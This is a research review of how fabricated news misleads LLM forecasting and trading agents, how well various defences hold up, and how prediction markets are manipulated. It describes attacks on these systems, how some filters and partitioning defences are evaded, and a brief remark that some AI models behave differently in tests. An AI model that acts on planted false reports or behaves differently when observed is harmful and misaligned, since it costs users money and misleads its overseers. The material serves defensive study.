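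Vaid also compared two network layouts. Cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the layout caused the difference. Warnings from honest agents had a clearer effect. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30% in those without. Timing mattered in smaller teams, where 20% of agents cheated after the same warning if the cheat they had seen carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

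## Tests of defences against fabricated news

The forecasting systems that false articles misled had little protection beyond their instructions. Lu and Zhang then added defences and repeated the attacks, as did *One Fabrication Is Enough*. Both also tested the defended systems on honest news, because a defence can do harm on days without an attack by rejecting true reports or changing sound decisions.

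### Approved publishers

An allow-list admits articles only from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang approved the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers in their archive. When five false articles per question carried the names of obscure outlets, the list cut the share of flipped forecasts from 74% to 14%, close to the 12% that flip by chance. The system's Brier score on genuine news hardly changed.

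The same articles flipped 77% of forecasts when they were labelled with the names of approved outlets. The list of approved outlets screened articles only by this label, which any publisher can write when a web crawler fills the archive. Verified web addresses or signed feeds would be harder to fake, but Lu and Zhang did not test them.

An allow-list could fail even with correct labels. *One Fabrication Is Enough* points out that it would probably admit press-release wires, which distribute announcements for a fee. In 2021, one wire carried a fake release about Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. A list based on how often outlets publish could also exclude a small specialist site like ForexLive, which gave the most useful warning on 7 April 2025.

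### A separate forecast from each article

Lu and Zhang also had the system make one forecast from each article alone, plus one without any article, and use the median as its final forecast. Each false article could then affect only one of the individual forecasts. With one false article per question, 18% of final forecasts flipped, compared with 56% without the defence. With five, 52% flipped, compared with 74%. The system usually made about seven individual forecasts, so those based on the five false articles formed a majority and determined the median. An attacker can choose to publish enough false articles to form that majority.

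On honest news, this defence, in which the model reads articles one at a time, improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. The small model tended to raise its probability as it read more articles, whatever they reported, and the defence removed that bias. It might not improve the score of a model without the bias.

### Predictable writing and crowded feeds

Language models tend to choose likely words, so another model can often predict their text more easily than a journalist's. A filter can therefore reject articles with low perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the median perplexity was 2.9 for false articles and 8.9 for real ones, and a cut-off that rejected 5% of real articles removed every false one. But when the attacker's model wrote less predictably, the filter caught only 31% of the false articles, and the rest still flipped 67% of forecasts.

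A different detector did no better in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, placing 226 of 230 false articles about prediction-market questions within the range of genuine news, although the researchers had not selected the articles to evade it. Even a perfect detector of machine writing would not reliably identify false news, because honest publishers also use AI and people can write false stories without it.

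In Wang and Saxena's test on three stocks, adding even 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not make a false report less influential. Those headlines came from a pool of only 12, so the largest feed repeated each one about 20 times. The test shows that volume alone does not help. Relevant material may help more, as it seemed to in the AIA Forecaster.

### Passage filtering

*One Fabrication Is Enough* tested two stronger defences. In passage filtering, the system retrieves five passages as usual. The forecasting model then reads each passage separately, with only the current date as context, and classifies it as fabricated or not. Software deletes the passages classified as fabricated, and the model forecasts from the rest. In 5% of cases no passages were left, and the model forecast from the question alone.

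On share-price questions, the filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles. The proportion of opposing forecasts that reversed fell from 74% to 23%, about the rate that random variation alone produces in this system.

The filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine recent articles that the researchers put in the same position as the false ones. With no attack, the filter changed 27% of decisions. Rerunning the undefended system changed 18%, so the filter itself accounts for about nine percentage points. It also made the system less likely to act. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% remained so and kept their direction.

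The filter removed only 35% of the articles that the researchers had made by changing one fact in a genuine article. These articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts whether or not the filter was on.

### Partitioned retrieval

Partitioned retrieval limits how many forecasts one article can influence. Software assigns each passage in the archive to one of eight parts by a rule that ignores its content. The system then runs once on each part, searching only that part and making a separate forecast. The final answer is the median of the eight forecasts.

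Suppose the eight runs predict that a share will rise by 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.6%. The median is 0.9%. If the run with the highest forecast finds a false article and predicts a fall of 4% instead, the median drops only to 0.7%. If the three highest runs do so, it is still a rise of 0.3%. With four, the median becomes

(−4 + 0.2) / 2 = −1.9%,

and the forecast reverses.

The defence reduced reversals from 82% to 14%. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the researchers gave the false article to all eight runs of the undefended system but only one run of the defended system. When the systems ran their own searches on a separate set of share-price questions, the rate was 22% for a single search and 14% for the partitioned system.

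With no fabricated news, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, while rerunning the same eight-forecast system without partitioning changed 9%. Partitioning also weakened the response to a genuine recent article by about a third. A true exclusive may appear in only one article, and partitioning hides it from most runs just as it hides a false report.

Several versions of one false story can end up in different parts of the partition. When four versions approached the story from different angles, the reversal rate rose from 15% to 38%, no better than without partitioning.

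### Both defences together

The two defences have different weaknesses, so the researchers combined them. Each of the eight runs filtered its own five passages before forecasting. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed when the systems did their own searching. About 9% reversed through random variation alone.

| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
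|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38.5% | 10.6% |
| 1 genuine with an altered fact | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 genuine with an altered fact | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 genuine with an altered fact | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 genuine with an altered fact | 25.9% | 17.9% |

Invented articles could reach many runs, but the filter deleted almost all of them. Altered articles often passed the filter. Each group of altered articles consisted of rewordings of a single one. A group of four reached too few runs to control the median. With a group of 16, an altered article got past the filter in 38% of runs.

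The researchers had decided beforehand to call the defence beaten if the rate rose at least ten points above its level with four altered articles and the rise was statistically significant. With 16 altered articles, the rate rose by 11 points to 17.9%, which met the rule. But the test covered only 42 questions, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and 17.9% was not clearly different from the 9% expected by chance. The protection had weakened but not collapsed, and the researchers did not test more than 16 articles.

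With no attack, the combined defence changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a plain rerun, and discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each run needed five calls to check passages and one to forecast, so a single answer took

8 × (5 + 1) = 48 model calls,

where the simplest system needs one.

Neither defence alone measurably reduced accuracy on honest news. But the undefended system predicted the direction of share prices correctly only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. Losing two fifths of its news might reduce a more accurate system's performance more.

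### Systems that search the open web

Partitioning requires control over the archive's index, to limit which passages each run may search. A system that uses a commercial search engine relies on an index that another company runs. It cannot confine each agent to a separate part of the web, so ten agents with ten different queries may all receive the same false page. The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system both search the web this way, so they could add only the filter of the two defences.

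The agents' owners could instead divide the pages after the search so that each source reaches only one agent. *One Fabrication Is Enough* lists this as a control it did not test. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that works on search results. A language model answers the question from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest group of pages whose answers do not contradict one another, and the first model answers from those pages alone. If two groups are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.

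If the second model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the pages are false, this procedure keeps exactly the honest pages. If the second model sometimes makes mistakes, the guarantee holds only when at most a fifth of the pages are false, and the probability of keeping only honest pages approaches 1 as the number of pages grows.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini answered questions from ten pages, and the attacker controlled the top one. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 77% to 49% without the defence, and from 76% to 70% with it. When nobody attacked, the defence lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The attack used prompt injection, but Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern for false facts.

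Fabricated breaking news is harder to defend against, because honest pages published before a supposed arrest cannot contradict it. The method drops pages that do not address the question, so a lone false report could be the only page left. The method also assumes that false pages rarely rank highly. That may be true for a search engine that favours established sites, but Lu and Zhang's archive ranked articles only by how closely they matched the query, and the highest-ranked false article came third or fourth on average.

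### Can the text alone reveal a false report?

Wang and Saxena argue against filters that look only at content. For example, two posts about a chief executive's arrest could be identical, even though one comes from a reporter who has just learned of it and the other from someone who made it up. A filter that uses only the text must treat them the same way. If it catches 90% of such lies, it also rejects 90% of the equally worded true reports, because their truth depends on an event outside the text.

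A model cannot tell a lie from a true report by the text alone if the two texts are identical, but real lies may imitate true reports less closely. Metales and colleagues came close to this condition in experiments with invented people, where models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates.

The invented articles in *One Fabrication Is Enough* were easier to recognize than the altered articles. Models flagged 98% of the invented articles and 46% of genuine passages, so the invented text contained clues. The filter removed 35% of the altered articles and 34% of ordinary genuine passages, so it could barely tell them apart, which is almost exactly what Wang and Saxena's argument predicts. A filter can therefore catch clumsy inventions but can't be relied on to catch careful alterations.

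Even useful clues are expensive to act on when false articles are rare. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is fabricated. With the rates above, the share of flagged passages that are really false is

0.001 × 0.98 / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.46) ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 470. The other 469 are genuine news that the agent would lose.

The argument applies only to a single report that nobody has yet checked. An agent can also consider who published the report, whether anyone else has the same information, and what happens in the next hour.

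### Defences that use more than the text

Researchers have proposed several defences of this kind, but have tested few of them against fabricated news.

| Defence | Status |
|---|---|
| Authenticated sources | Proposed |
| Confirmation from separately sourced feeds | Partly tested, by merging copies |
| More uncertainty when sources conflict | Proposed |
| Limits on trade size | In use, but untested against fabricated news |
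| Waiting before acting | Proposed in outline |

**Authenticated sources.** Wang and Saxena suggest that agents act only on claims signed by the company concerned, such as its filings in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. A stranger's post would then have no effect, but the agents would also miss every true rumour and most original reporting, which are unsigned. Official channels can also carry false claims, which these agents would believe. In 2015, someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in EDGAR, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

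In practice, agents rarely check where text comes from. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 26 AI systems that trade options or advise on them, including the interfaces of eight brokers. None authenticated its text sources or checked its market data against a second source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance.

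**Separate confirmation.** *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule for when one report confirms another. Software traces each report back to the evidence it originally rests on, called its roots, and keeps only the roots that the system's policy accepts. Two reports count as independent only if each has at least one accepted root and they share none. The Reuters story of 7 April 2025 traced back to a CNBC banner that had no source, so the two would have failed the test.

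Metales and colleagues tested a simpler version that requires no provenance record. They inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, used software to group reports that looked like copies or rewrites, and showed a language model only one report from each group. This reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites, but only to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and ten for the smaller Llama 3.2.

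This is good evidence that merging copies helps. It doesn't show how much genuine news an agent would lose by waiting for a second, separately sourced report. Outlets with different recorded sources may also share an unrecorded one or have agreed on a lie.

When sources conflict, Lu and Zhang want forecasting systems to widen their stated uncertainty instead of settling on a median. The tests with two opposing false articles showed that models seldom do this on their own. In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaced the agents' average only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so these warnings almost never affected the answer.

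A rule in ordinary software could act on such doubts, for example by blocking a trade unless seven of eight separate forecasts agree. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related "firewall" that limits or rejects belief changes backed by weak evidence. Such rules create a new weakness, since an attacker could stop an agent from trading just by publishing something that contradicts the honest news.

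A limit on trade size does not require anyone to recognize a false report. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a false report led an agent with $20,000 to spend about $16,000. If an agent could trade no more than 5% of its account on one unconfirmed report, it would spend $1,000, and 1,000 such agents would spend $1 million instead of $16 million. The attack success rate might not fall, because any changed order counts as a success, however small. The limit would also restrict trades on true reports, and a series of false reports could still lead to large trades unless the limit applied to their combined total.

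The limit has to sit outside the language model, where false text cannot influence it. Ten of the 22 options systems in the review that can place orders enforce a limit of this kind. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an earlier review by the same researchers, found that no academic trading system enforced a loss limit outside the model.

For options, limiting the size of the order is not enough. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 a share, buys another at $95 as protection, and keeps $1 a share from the two trades. If the shares become worthless, it loses

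(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If false information persuades the agent to leave out the protection, and it still collects $1 a share, the possible loss becomes

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

The agent has sold one contract in both cases, so a limit on the number of contracts would apply equally to both. For an uncovered call option, which obliges the seller to deliver shares at a fixed price, the possible loss has no upper limit. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend calculating the largest possible loss before each order and blocking the order if that loss exceeds a set amount. Four of the 22 systems do this. These counts come from public documentation, and the researchers did not attack the systems to test whether the limits held.

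*One Fabrication Is Enough* suggests giving more weight to articles that have been in the archive longer, but does not test the idea. It did find that short-term forecasts are the most exposed. The same false articles reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts and 54% of 30-day forecasts.

A calculation shows what an hour's delay could be worth. Suppose an agent gives a report even odds. If the report is true, there is a 90% chance that another outlet will carry it within the hour, and if it is false, a 5% chance. After an hour of silence, the odds are

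1/1 × 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.11,

a probability of about 10%. If a second outlet does carry the report, the probability rises to 95%. The agent pays for this knowledge by trading after others have moved the price.

The benefit of waiting for a second report depends on how readily outlets repeat false ones. If outlets repeat 60% of false reports within the hour, as CNBC and Reuters did with the tariff rumour, a second report raises the probability that the story is true only from 50% to 60%. An agent that waits must still find out whether the second outlet had its own source.

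## Manipulation of prediction markets

Anyone who wants to influence a prediction market has to risk money, whereas publishing a false article costs almost nothing. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than that expects to profit by buying, and the purchase raises the price. The price therefore reflects what many traders believe. If a manipulator pushes it to an unrealistic level, other traders can profit by pushing it back.

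Combined monthly trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Dai, Jia and Yu in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

### What it costs to move a price

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analysed a type of market in which this cost is easy to calculate. Software displays a current probability for each outcome and trades with anyone who wants to change it. A trader who changes the probability of an outcome from r to r′ receives

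b × ln(r′/r)

if that outcome occurs, and pays if the result is negative. The market's sponsor chooses the number b. Under this rule, a trader who cares only about average profit does best by moving the probability to what he or she really believes.

The software carries out these changes by selling contracts. If it has sold q₁ "yes" contracts and q₂ "no" contracts, traders have paid in total, apart from a constant,

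C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and the price of "yes" is e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

Suppose b is 100 and the price of "yes" is 0.5. To raise it to 0.9, a manipulator must buy 100 × ln 9, or about 219.7 contracts, which costs

100 × (ln 10 − ln 2) = $160.94.

If the true probability is 0.5, the contracts pay 219.7 × 0.5 = $109.86 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose $51.08. The table gives the figures for other pushes from the same starting point.

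| New price of "yes" | Cost of the contracts | Expected loss if the true probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $10.54 | $0.50 |
| 60% | $22.31 | $2.04 |
| 70% | $51.08 | $8.72 |
| 90% | $160.94 | $51.08 |
| 99% | $391.20 | $161.44 |

A trader who knows the true probability and moves the price back from 90% to 50% expects to gain the $51.08 that the manipulator expects to lose. If the manipulator pushes the price up again, the next correction earns another $51.08 on average, so restoring the false price ten times costs the manipulator more than $500. But a small distortion, such as a price of 55%, costs the manipulator only 50 cents on average, and correcting it earns the same amount, which may not be worth anyone's time.

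The sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by choosing a larger b. With b at 1,000, the push from 50% to 90% costs $1,609. But a larger b also raises the sponsor's possible loss, because the software pays traders for improving the forecast. The total paid depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many trades are made. In a market that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, which is $69 when b is 100 and $693 when b is 1,000.

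Polymarket and Kalshi instead match traders' orders with one another, so the cost of a push depends on how many offers are waiting. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* looked at Kalshi's contract on JD Vance winning the next US presidential election and found that moving the price from 30 to 33 cents would take a little more than $30,000. Moving the price for a 2028 Senate race in Ohio would have been much cheaper. (The newsletter's author receives consulting income from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that has announced an investment in Kalshi.)

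### How a manipulator could improve accuracy

The profit from correcting a false price is central to the theoretical result in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009). The paper models a market with one manipulator, a trader who cares about the price as well as money. The manipulator has a target price and dislikes deviations from it in proportion to the square of their size. The other traders are uncertain what the target is.

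In the model, the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices, because other traders expect it and adjust for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average. It raises the profit from informed trading, so more traders become informed.

For example, suppose the rule has b = 100, the price is 50%, and $10 of research would show that the true probability is 60%. Moving the price from 50% to 60% earns an expected $2.01, so nobody does the research and the price stays wrong. If a manipulator pushes the price to 90%, moving it from there to 60% earns an expected $31.12, so someone pays for the research and corrects the price, which leaves the market more accurate than if the manipulator had stayed away.

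The argument fails for smaller pushes. If the manipulator lowers the price only to 45%, correcting it earns $4.52, so the $10 research is still not worth doing, and the error has grown from 10 points to 15.

The example also assumes that traders suspect the price is wrong before they pay for research. If they thought the jump to 90% reflected real information, they might trade in the same direction. Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. A cautious trader with little money might leave a large error uncorrected.

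In the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues from the theory that rich manipulators with a political agenda would be good for markets on climate change, because their trades carry no information about the outcome and other traders can profit from them. He also says that two laboratory studies confirmed the theory's predictions.

Some real attempts have failed in the way the theory suggests. Free Systems recounts how a large order in October 2012 raised Mitt Romney's price on the prediction market Intrade from about 41 to 49 cents, after which the price quickly fell back. But historical cases have the same weakness as the market shocks of 2010 to 2026, since nobody knows how the price would have moved otherwise.

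### Random bets on Manifold

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) solved this problem by choosing their manipulations at random. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website with about 10,000 active users at the time. In each market, they bet enough to raise or lower the probability by 5 percentage points, or did nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

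At the end, prices were still higher on average where Rasooly and Rozzi had bet "yes", and lower where they had bet "no", than they would have been without the bets. Other traders had reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week.

Manipulation had a weaker effect in markets with more traders or more trading, and in those where another website offered a market on the same question. In the latter, traders could compare the two prices, so they had less reason to treat Manifold's price as information.

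The effects of the bets on the price probably lasted partly because the bets were small. Manifold prices its contracts with a different formula from Hanson's. Its software holds a reserve of "yes" and "no" contracts and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If it holds 100 of each, raising the probability from 50% to 55% costs about $10.55, with an expected loss of about 50 cents, almost the same as in the table. Other traders gain very little by correcting such a small error, and 55% looks as plausible as 50%. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a much larger push might have persuaded fewer traders.

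Manifold's users also have unusual motives, since in the main experiment they could only donate their winnings to charity, and many played for reputation. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for US dollars. Prices again moved back substantially, but the average in the "yes" markets always stayed above the average in the "no" markets.

A 1998 experiment by Camerer had the opposite result. He placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the betting pool had different rules and traders, that the races took place soon afterwards, and that bettors may have agreed more closely about the right odds because the event was of a familiar kind.

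These results give an agent that reads prices a reason to check how heavily a market is traded before relying on it. Free Systems advises broadcasters to ignore thinly traded markets. It also advises prediction market companies to use a time-averaged price instead of the last trade for anything shown on television. If a manipulator raises a price from 50% to 90% for five minutes, the average over an hour rises by only 3.3 points. But an hourly average is slow to reflect real news and does not protect against a distortion that lasts for weeks.

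### Wealthy traders and herding

Rasooly and Rozzi made one small bet per market. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used a simulation to study a "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest. The simulated bettors trade on an election in which public support for a candidate drifts at random. In each period, every bettor receives a noisy signal of that support and updates an estimate:

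new estimate = (1 − s) × signal + s × old estimate.

The bettor's stubbornness, s, is a number between 0 and 1 and averages 0.3. If an estimate is off by 20 points and the next signal is exactly right, the updated estimate is still off by 6 points when s is 0.3 and by 18 points when s is 0.9.

The whale consistently misjudges the candidate's support, which shifts the market price in proportion to both the size of the misjudgement and the whale's share of the money in the market. Across a wide range of settings, the other bettors soon correct the price. The distortion is larger and lasts longer when they learn slowly or herd. Herding here means basing their estimates partly on the market price, so it helps to sustain a distorted price.

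Recovery depends on the assumption that every simulated bettor's signal is right on average, so the bettors as a group always have the information they need to correct for the whale. A false news report that reached all of them would violate this assumption.

The model also assumes that the whale is wrong, whereas real observers have to guess whether a whale is wrong. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader whose bets, reportedly worth $45 million, raised Donald Trump's odds on Polymarket in 2024. According to Free Systems, there is little reason to think this was manipulation, because the trader had commissioned private polls and seemed to be trying to make money. An agent that saw only the price rise could not have known whether the whale was biased or well informed.

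Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets that kept out very large traders. PredictIt, for example, limited traders to $3,500 per market, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. Smart and colleagues think operators of election markets in particular should consider limits on trades or budgets. Such limits work only if traders can't get around them by opening more accounts.

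### Markets made up of AI traders

Traders can correct a manipulated price only if some of them know better, which is less likely if they all make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents trading under Hanson's rule, with b set to 100. Ten agents took turns betting on which of two answers to a question was correct. Each agent started with $100, saw the current prices and stated its confidence in an answer. It bet only if its confidence was higher than the price, and it spent a share of its money equal to the gap. For example, an agent that was 95% sure when the price was 50% spent $45 of its initial $100, which raised the price to 68%.

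Most of the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The errors of any two honest agents correlated at 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent answering alone. Markets with 5 to 40 agents all scored between 66% and 70%.

Begin and colleagues compared four families of small models and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents provide about as much information as 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

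Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people or other models rated more highly. Between versions of the same model from before and after this stage, the correlation between errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so it made fewer errors, but those errors were more alike.

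These markets had very little information to combine, because all ten agents read the same question and had no evidence of their own. Agents that each searched for news might disagree more, and a market might then do better than a single agent. The questions may also have inflated the correlation, because they came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions that models tend to pick up in training. Begin and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters, so the figure of 1.4 may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

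### Markets compared with debate

Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate among the agents. In both, they instructed some agents to work out the correct answer and then bet or argue against it.

| Dishonest agents out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, but worse when most were dishonest. The market's advantage with nine dishonest agents is clear, but debate's advantage with one dishonest agent is less certain because the margins of error overlap. Begin and colleagues also report 67.6% for a market with no dishonest agents. Another set of runs with only honest agents scored 68.0%, so a single dishonest agent probably made little difference.

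The market may have held up better because lying cost the liars money. Agents carried their winnings and losses across 50 questions, so those that bet against the correct answer had less to bet with later. In a debate, an agent that has been wrong 20 times can argue as forcefully as before. Still, 59.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers, and one honest agent working alone beat the market in every row of the table.

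In another test, Begin and colleagues programmed the dishonest agents not to bet when the price of the correct answer was already above 65 cents. With nine such agents, market accuracy rose to 75.2%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the cost of overturning a strong consensus deters manipulators, but these agents stopped because they were programmed to. A manipulator who wants to mislead people who read the price may be willing to take the loss.

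### Moving the price that settles a contract

A manipulator who distorts a forecast usually loses money when the truth comes out, but not if they can change the outcome on which the contract pays, as the large holder in Polymarket's UMA vote could. Dai and colleagues studied another way to change the outcome, in contracts that depend on the price of Bitcoin.

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. The official price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin just before the window closed to push the price to the winning side. Bitcoin's price typically moves by less than 0.07% in five minutes, so a small push could be enough to change the payout, even if the price corrected a few seconds later.

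After the contract launched, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of a window, relative to the rest of the window. The increase was largest in windows where the outcome was still close to even. On average, about a tenth of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, and about a quarter in the close windows, whereas a move caused by genuine news would have lasted longer.

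Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of windows with the most one-sided trading at the end. The table shows how often the less likely side won when that late trading supported it.

| Price of the favourite ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins in normal windows | Underdog wins after a large late push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
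| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

This comparison alone does not prove manipulation, because large late purchases help the side they support whatever the buyer's motive. The quick reversals and the absence of the pattern before the launch are better evidence. Dai and colleagues also considered whether firms that had sold contracts were buying Bitcoin to hedge. Such firms would have had almost no risk left to hedge when one side was already at 90 cents or more, and they would normally have bought gradually rather than in the last ten seconds.

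The amount of money involved is harder to establish. Dai and colleagues labelled 821 wallets as manipulators because each had traded in at least five of the suspicious windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Together, these wallets gained $8.2 million in those windows over about two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The same wallets roughly broke even in normal windows. But selecting wallets by profit also picks up lucky traders, who would be expected to break even in normal windows too, and there may have been many of them among the roughly 243,000 wallets.

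The pushes also affected people and agents that never used Polymarket. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin's price at the close becomes less informative because some of the last orders come from someone who knows nothing about its value. Hanson and Oprea reach a more hopeful result, but they study a manipulator who wants to influence a forecast, not one who profits by changing how a contract pays.

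### Longer windows and average prices

A longer window gives Bitcoin's price more time to move so far from its starting level that a small push no longer matters. In Dai and colleagues' model, a push can change the result only if earlier buy and sell orders nearly cancel out. If informed traders place 40% of the orders, the chance that they nearly cancel out is 50% after one order, 42% after two and about 10% after ten. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits the prediction. At its closes, late trading on Binance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal afterwards.

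Polymarket fixed the five-minute contract in another way. From 14 August 2026, it used the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of the price at a single moment, so a push in the final ten seconds has only a sixth of its former effect on the official price.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change to a 60-second average with 79 days under the new rule. Before the change, underdogs trading at 10 cents or less won 27% of the time after a large late push in their favour. Under the new rule, such underdogs won 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% in normal windows. Last-second trading no longer moved Bitcoin's price measurably, and the extra reversals in close windows disappeared.

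Some manipulators may have stopped for fear of attention, since the first version of the study appeared on 30 June and Bloomberg reported on it in July. But the rule change also removed most of the reason to push the price in the last ten seconds. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had switched to pushing it for the full minute.

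## Simulations of markets with many AI agents

Wang and Saxena used historical prices to estimate what 1,000 misled agents would buy, so their estimate leaves out how much the purchases would raise the price and how other agents would react to the rise. A simulated market can include both. Researchers program the agents and the market, let every order affect the price, and then rerun the same days with one thing changed.

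Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, gives two other reasons to simulate. The interaction of many learning algorithms is too complex to work out with equations, and market data do not show which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein also expects the results to carry over to real markets, because an AI agent does not know whether it is in an experiment. That may be true of the simple algorithms in Goldstein's simulations, but it is less safe to assume for language models, since Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests. Even an agent that follows the same strategy in both settings will get different results if the simulated market is unlike the real one.

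### How the simulated agents trade

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a few thousand clients, each with an agent that manages a portfolio of cash and shares in 20 large US companies. The agents follow fixed rules and use no language model, but Kohli set the rules to match measurements of real language models where possible. Before the agents trade, prices follow real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, which the simulation cuts into blocks of about 20 days and reshuffles.

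An agent's view of a share has a part common to all AI models, a part common to the clients of one provider, and a part specific to the client. In the main version, these account for 29%, 31% and 40% of the variation in views. The split between the first two comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which measured how similarly language models trade. Every agent also expects recent price trends to continue.

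The average correlation between two clients' views is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

Here 0.6 is the part of a view that comes from the models, 0.48 is the share of that part common to all of them, and 0.66 is the chance that two clients use the same provider. The 0.66 reflects chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the world total. By the formula for the effective number of reports, any number of such clients counts as at most 1/0.49, or about 2.0, independent investors. If no two clients shared a provider, the limit would still be only 3.5.

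An agent acts on new views only when its client talks to it. 10% of clients do so after a day with no market move, 25% after a typical daily move, and 70% after a move four times as large. But agents apply risk rules every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target and reduce a client's shares when prices start to swing more. For example, a client who normally keeps 60% of the portfolio in shares has a target of 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility reaches 24%, the agent cuts the shares to 30%. 30% of agents have a loss limit and halve a client's shares once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

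The simulation adds up the agents' orders in each share and changes its price by

volatility × √(net orders not yet absorbed / daily volume).

If a share's price typically moves 1% a day, net sales equal to 1% of a day's volume lower it by 0.1%, and net sales four times as large lower it by 0.2%. This formula represents all other investors.

### More agents, larger falls

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. The fall grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share, which is consistent with the price formula. These are rough estimates from three runs each. In another set of runs, the main version with a 5% share produced 1.95% instead of 1.41%.

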